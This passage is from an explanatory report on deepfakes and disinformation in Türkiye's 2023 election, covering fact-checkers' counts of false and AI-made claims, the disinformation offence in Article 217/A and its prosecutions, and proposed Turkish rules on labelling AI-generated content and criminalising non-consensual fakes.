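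At least one real deepfake did circulate, though, and it made Kılıçdaroğlu look good. In early May a Twitter user with 11 followers used AI to clone his voice, so that he appeared to deliver his candidacy speech in fluent English. The user labelled the video as AI-made, but it went viral and some people believed it. "The apple of my eye speaks English too," one admirer wrote. Teyit exposed it two days later. The video may not be typical of deepfakes used in attacks, but Kurt Yılmaz also found that satire was the most common type among deepfakes of political leaders on YouTube.

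Teyit's figures show the types of falsehood but not the tools used to produce them. Of the 151 circulating claims Teyit checked, it labelled 46 "manipulation", which covers any deceptive alteration of real information or images, with or without AI. The most common label was "false connection", which was applied to 49 claims and usually involves no editing. A claim can have several labels. The rally video is not among the 46 because Teyit counted it in its 50 checks of politicians' statements.

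Teyit also sorted 108 of the false claims by political target. Of these, 44 targeted Kılıçdaroğlu's Nation Alliance and 22 targeted Erdoğan's People's Alliance. Sixteen appeared to support Erdoğan's side and eight to support Kılıçdaroğlu's. The imbalance is large, but it could partly reflect what users reported to Teyit and what its staff chose to check.

In *Türkiye'de Yapay Zekânın Dezenformasyon Karnesi*, Karakoç Keskin (2025) searched four Turkish fact-checking sites for the term "artificial intelligence", removed repeats and irrelevant results, and classified the 114 remaining fact-checks of AI-made content.

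| | Teyit | Karakoç Keskin |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January to May 2023 | January 2023 to August 2024 |
| Source | Teyit's own checks | Teyit, Doğruluk Payı, Doğrula and the state news agency's Teyithattı |
| What qualified | Circulating claims about the election | AI-made falsehoods on any subject |
| Total | 151 | 114 |
| Politics | All | 31 |
| From Turkish-language accounts | Not counted | 33 |

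Politics was the largest category, with 31 items. Lifestyle was next with 27, including a picture of a nonexistent "cat flower" that scammers used to sell seeds. Not all the political items were about elections. Six used the faces and voices of politicians, including Erdoğan and İmamoğlu, to advertise fake investments, and four concerned wars such as those in Gaza and Ukraine.

The two samples cannot be combined to calculate AI's share of false content, because Karakoç Keskin left out everything made without AI. As a rough comparison, even if all 31 political items in her study had been about the 2023 election, they would equal only about a fifth of the claims that Teyit alone checked in five months. The real share was probably far smaller, unless the fact-checkers missed many AI fakes, which is possible because the best ones are the hardest to notice. Her keyword search would also have missed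 any article that used only the word "deepfake".

Neither sample measures how many people saw each item or changed their vote because of it. Can Semercioğlu of Teyit told WIRED that the rally video was "quite effective", but Teyit has published no evidence that it affected voters. A count of fact-checks also gives every item the same weight, so the video that Erdoğan played in Istanbul and his claim that his party had built İzmir's airport count equally in Teyit's total of 50 statement checks.

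## Turkish law and the debate on regulating AI-generated political content

Türkiye already had a criminal law against false information when the 2023 campaign began. It applies however the content was made, so it can cover spliced clips as well as deepfakes. The rules that ministries have worked on since then are mostly about AI, so they would not cover the spliced rally video.

### The disinformation law

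Parliament passed Law No. 7418 on 13 October 2022, seven months before the election. The law gave online news sites the protection of the Press Law and made "publicly spreading misleading information" an offence under Article 217/A of the Penal Code. Many people know it as the "censorship law", according to *Sansür Yasası Davaları* (2026), a report by MLSA, a Turkish association that defends journalists and observes their trials.

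The legal scholar Küçük reproduces the text of the article. A person commits the offence, and faces one to three years in prison, only if all of these conditions hold:

- The information is untrue.
- It concerns the country's internal or external security, public order or general health.
- The person spreads it publicly, in a way liable to disturb public peace.
- The person's sole motive is to create anxiety, fear or panic among the public.

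The penalty rises by half for people who hide their identity or act for an organisation.

Opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the article. A majority of the court refused on 8 November 2023, six months after the election, but interpreted the offence narrowly. According to MLSA's summary, the ruling does not require journalists to establish the absolute truth as a prosecutor would, and a report that matches the "apparent reality" when it is published can count as true for that moment. It also excludes opinions from the offence and requires that the accused knew the information was untrue when they spread it.

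Several judges dissented. The court's president, Zühtü Arslan, warned that the state could end up with a monopoly on deciding what is real. Another judge, Hasan Tahsin Gökcan, objected that the safeguards came from the majority's interpretation, while the article itself contains only the words "untrue information". Other dissenters noted that the article does not require a clear and imminent danger, so a court could convict someone without evidence of a concrete threat to public peace.

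### What prosecutors could use in May 2023

Older offences covered private images and defamation. Under Article 134 of the Penal Code, unlawfully disclosing images or sound from someone's private life carries two to five years in prison. Article 136 sets two to four years for unlawfully passing on personal data. Insult, under Article 125, carries three months to two years or a fine. Slander, under Article 267, carries one to four years, but only if the accuser knows the other person is innocent and wants to trigger an investigation or official penalty.

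Police cited privacy and personal-data offences, among others, in the İnce case, so prosecutors did not need a new law to open it. The court returned the indictment because the evidence was weak and the charges were vague, so a new offence would not have helped. Article 217/A fits the footage poorly because a candidate's sex life is not a matter of security, public order or general health.

Article 217/A fits the rally video better. The CHP's complaint appears to invoke it, since one of the offences it lists is deliberately spreading misleading information. The video was misleading, it concerned national security and Erdoğan showed it in public. Whether it could disturb public peace is arguable. The motive is a much bigger obstacle, because Erdoğan was presumably trying to win votes, not solely to frighten people. Read literally, the article excludes most campaign lies for the same reason.

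Slander would also have been hard to prove. The CHP would have needed to show that Erdoğan wanted to trigger an investigation of Kılıçdaroğlu, but turning voters against him was reason enough to play the video.

The Supreme Electoral Council supervises campaigns under Law No. 298, and its decisions are final. The law restricts some campaign material, including the use of the Turkish flag and religious phrases in printed matter. An emergency decree in 2017 removed the council's power to penalise private broadcasters for one-sided coverage, so the council could not use that power against private channels that carried the rally.

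### Free-expression objections and the government's reply

The Venice Commission, a body of legal experts that advises the Council of Europe, examined the draft of Article 217/A shortly before parliament voted. According to MLSA's summary, it accepted that fighting disinformation can be a legitimate aim, but found the wording too vague for people to know what they could safely say. It also saw no pressing need for the article because Türkiye already had other offences that protected public peace. It warned of self-censorship, especially around elections, and recommended that parliament not enact the article.

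The government said the law would address misinformation in the press and on social media, according to Cyprus Mail's *Turkey's disinformation bill to have pre-election chilling effect* (2022). It also argued that the law was in line with rules in the United States, Germany, France and the United Kingdom, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Venice Commission recommends Turkey not enact controversial article of ‘disinformation’ bill*. Bekir Bozdağ, then justice minister, replied to critics that the law's disputed article would apply only to attempts to disturb the peace of society as a whole. He gave examples of mass unrest, such as the Gezi protests of 2013.

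Sinan Aygül was the first journalist jailed under the article. In December 2022 he posted that a police officer and a soldier were suspects in the sexual abuse of a 14-year-old in Tatvan, a town in eastern Türkiye. The provincial governor called him the same night, and Aygül then posted the governor's denial and apologised for publishing the claim without checking it. Police detained him the next day, and he spent eight days in custody. A court sentenced him to ten months in prison, but the Court of Cassation overturned the conviction and he was acquitted in 2024.

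The Constitutional Court's narrow reading evidently did not stop judges from jailing someone over a dispute about how elections are run. Nasuh Mahruki, a former head of the search and rescue group AKUT, was jailed on 20 November 2024, nine months after the court published that reading, after he disputed a statement about electronic voting by the head of the Supreme Electoral Council. He was released on 5 December and later received a deferred sentence of 11 months and 20 days, which stays off his record if he commits no new offence for five years.

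At least 33 journalists faced legal consequences in the article's first year, according to the European Centre for Press and Media Freedom (ECPMF). MLSA counts 4,590 people under investigation in the first two years, and at least 65 journalists by February 2025. On those figures, known journalists make up less than 2% of the people investigated. MLSA says journalists and media workers account for more than 72% of the cases it observed, but it specialises in their trials, so that share is a poor guide to who gets investigated in general.

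MLSA found that no journalist had received a final prison sentence under the article. It adds that every completed trial of a journalist ended in acquittal, but its own table lists a deferred ten-month sentence for Yüsra Batıhan. These outcomes give the government some support, since higher courts have corrected at least one bad conviction and the article has not led to mass imprisonment of reporters. But they do not answer the objection to the process itself, because someone who expects an investigation, a week in custody and years of hearings has good reason not to publish, even if acquittal is likely.

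Critics in parliament have since challenged the article. Two opposition members, Bayhan and Karaca (2026), submitted a bill on the subject in April 2026, and it went to the Justice Committee. The reasoning attached to another bill, in the records of the TBMM (Türkiye's parliament), describes the offence as a serious source of pressure on press freedom.

### Rules for AI in advertising

A bill submitted to parliament in June 2024 would have set general duties for AI systems, with fines of up to 35 million lira or 7% of annual turnover. That October, parliament decided to set up a research commission on AI.

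The clearest rules now in force cover commercial advertising. The Trade Ministry's changes to the advertising regulation appeared in the Official Gazette on 1 July 2026 and took effect on 1 August, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *New digital ad rules take effect Aug. 1*. Advertisers must disclose the use of AI if an advertisement features a digital character that viewers could not tell from a real person. They may not use an AI replica of a real person to imply that the person used or endorsed a product. TRT Haber's *Sosyal medyada yeni dönem* reported that social media content creators must also label AI characters.

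The ban on fake endorsements seems to cover the investment scams in Karakoç Keskin's sample that used politicians' faces and voices, but people who run such scams are already breaking the law, so another rule may not deter them. The regulation does not apply to a campaign video that attacks a rival, because such a video does not sell anything.

### The 13th Judicial Reform Package

The Justice Ministry's plans go further. Turkish governments regularly bundle changes to many laws into a single "judicial package". The 12th, which parliament passed on 16 July 2026, covered matters such as auctions of inherited property, notaries' records and the work of administrative courts (Yılmaz and Nogay, 2026, *12. Yargı Paketi, TBMM Genel Kurulunda kabul edildi*).

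In mid-November 2026 several outlets reported that the 13th package would deal with deepfakes. Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye considers labeling requirements for AI-generated content* listed possible measures, including mandatory labels on AI-generated content and stronger action against fake audio and images used for fraud. It cited the newspaper Türkiye, which had spoken to ministry sources. The package might also set age limits for AI tools, though these would be hard to enforce because most services operate internationally. Justice Minister Akın Gürlek had earlier named faster trials, better criminal justice and action against cybercrime as the package's priorities.

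According to the reports, fraud and other cybercrime prompted the new measures. TGRT Haber's *Yapay zekaya yasal fren* (2026) likewise described work on fake audio, fake images and fraud. None of this reporting presents the measures as a response to the 2023 election.

It is less clear who wants a separate offence of making fake images or recordings of people without their consent. In the original report in Türkiye, *Adalet Bakanlığı devrede! Sahte görüntüye gerçek ceza yolda* (2026), the journalist Gamze Erdoğan attributes the demand to a lawyer, Oğuz Demir, who wanted prosecutors to be able to act on such a fake before anyone used it in another crime. That evening, Haber's *Deepfake suçlarına yeni düzenleme! İzinsiz görüntü ve ses üretmek suç sayılacak* (2026) presented the offence as part of the ministry's package, with Demir only commenting on it. The next day, Hürriyet Daily News wrote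 that "authorities" were considering it.

The ministry may well have adopted the idea, or may have had it already. But Demir is the only named person behind it, and other outlets could easily have turned a lawyer's suggestion into reported government policy as they retold the story. A draft would settle the question, but none appears to have been published by early December. On 22 November, Habertürk was still asking in the headline of *13. Yargı Paketi ne zaman çıkacak, Meclis'e geldi mi?* (2026) whether the package had reached parliament.

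The outlets also differ on what must be labelled. Hürriyet Daily News describes a labelling requirement for AI-generated content in general, while A Haber mentions one only for fakes that use a person's face or voice. Hürriyet's version would cover synthetic landscapes and cartoons as well as deepfakes of politicians.

Demir makes the best case for a new offence. Existing law mostly punishes what people do with a fake, such as defrauding or blackmailing someone, and it may not help a victim until that harm has happened. This approach is weak against sexual fakes, which humiliate the person shown even if nobody asks for money. Article 134 may not cover them either, because it protects images from a person's private life and a fabricated scene never took place.

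The history of Article 217/A is a reason to draft any such offence narrowly. An offence that covered every unauthorised imitation would also cover satire and the apparently harmless voice clone that made Kılıçdaroğlu seem to speak fluent English. Exceptions for parody and journalism would help, as would a requirement that the maker intended to deceive or humiliate, but the November reports mention neither.

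### The proposals applied to the two episodes

A duty to label AI-generated content would not have covered the rally video, because its editor joined two real recordings. Parliament could extend the duty to any misleading edit, but campaign advertisements consist of edited footage, so an official or a judge would have to decide which edits mislead. Arslan raised the same problem about Article 217/A.

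Labels have limits even for actual deepfakes. Some viewers believed the clone of Kılıçdaroğlu's voice even though its maker had labelled it. If the İnce footage was made with AI, its maker would have had good reason not to label it. Requiring platforms to detect and label such content might be more effective, but detection tools make mistakes, and viewers used to labels could mistake an unlabelled fake for a real recording.

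A consent offence would suit the İnce case better, but only if prosecutors could prove that the footage was fake, which nobody has publicly done. If it was real, the existing privacy offence would apply. Together, the two offences would make it illegal to spread the footage against his will whether it was real or fake, provided that the new offence covered sharing fakes as well as making them. Prosecutors would still have to find the people responsible, and the actual case failed because they could not.

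The rally video's legal status would depend largely on how the law defined a fake recording. Kılıçdaroğlu did not consent to appearing beside Karayılan, but his face, voice and words were genuine, so an offence limited to AI imitations would not apply. A broader offence might, but if it punished only making a fake, it would apply to the unknown editor and not to the politician who played the video to a crowd.

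Even a law that covered showing the video would be very hard to enforce against a sitting president. Under Article 105 of the constitution, a majority of all members of parliament must first propose an investigation of the president for an alleged crime. Three-fifths must then vote to open it, and two-thirds must vote to send the case to the Constitutional Court for trial. The CHP's complaint faced the same barrier. Erdoğan's alliance held a majority before and after the 2023 election, so the opposition could not have taken even the first step alone.

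A regulator could more easily punish the television channels that carry a rally. Channels broadcasting live on 7 May could not have checked the video before it first aired, but they could have checked it before Erdoğan's campaign played it again.
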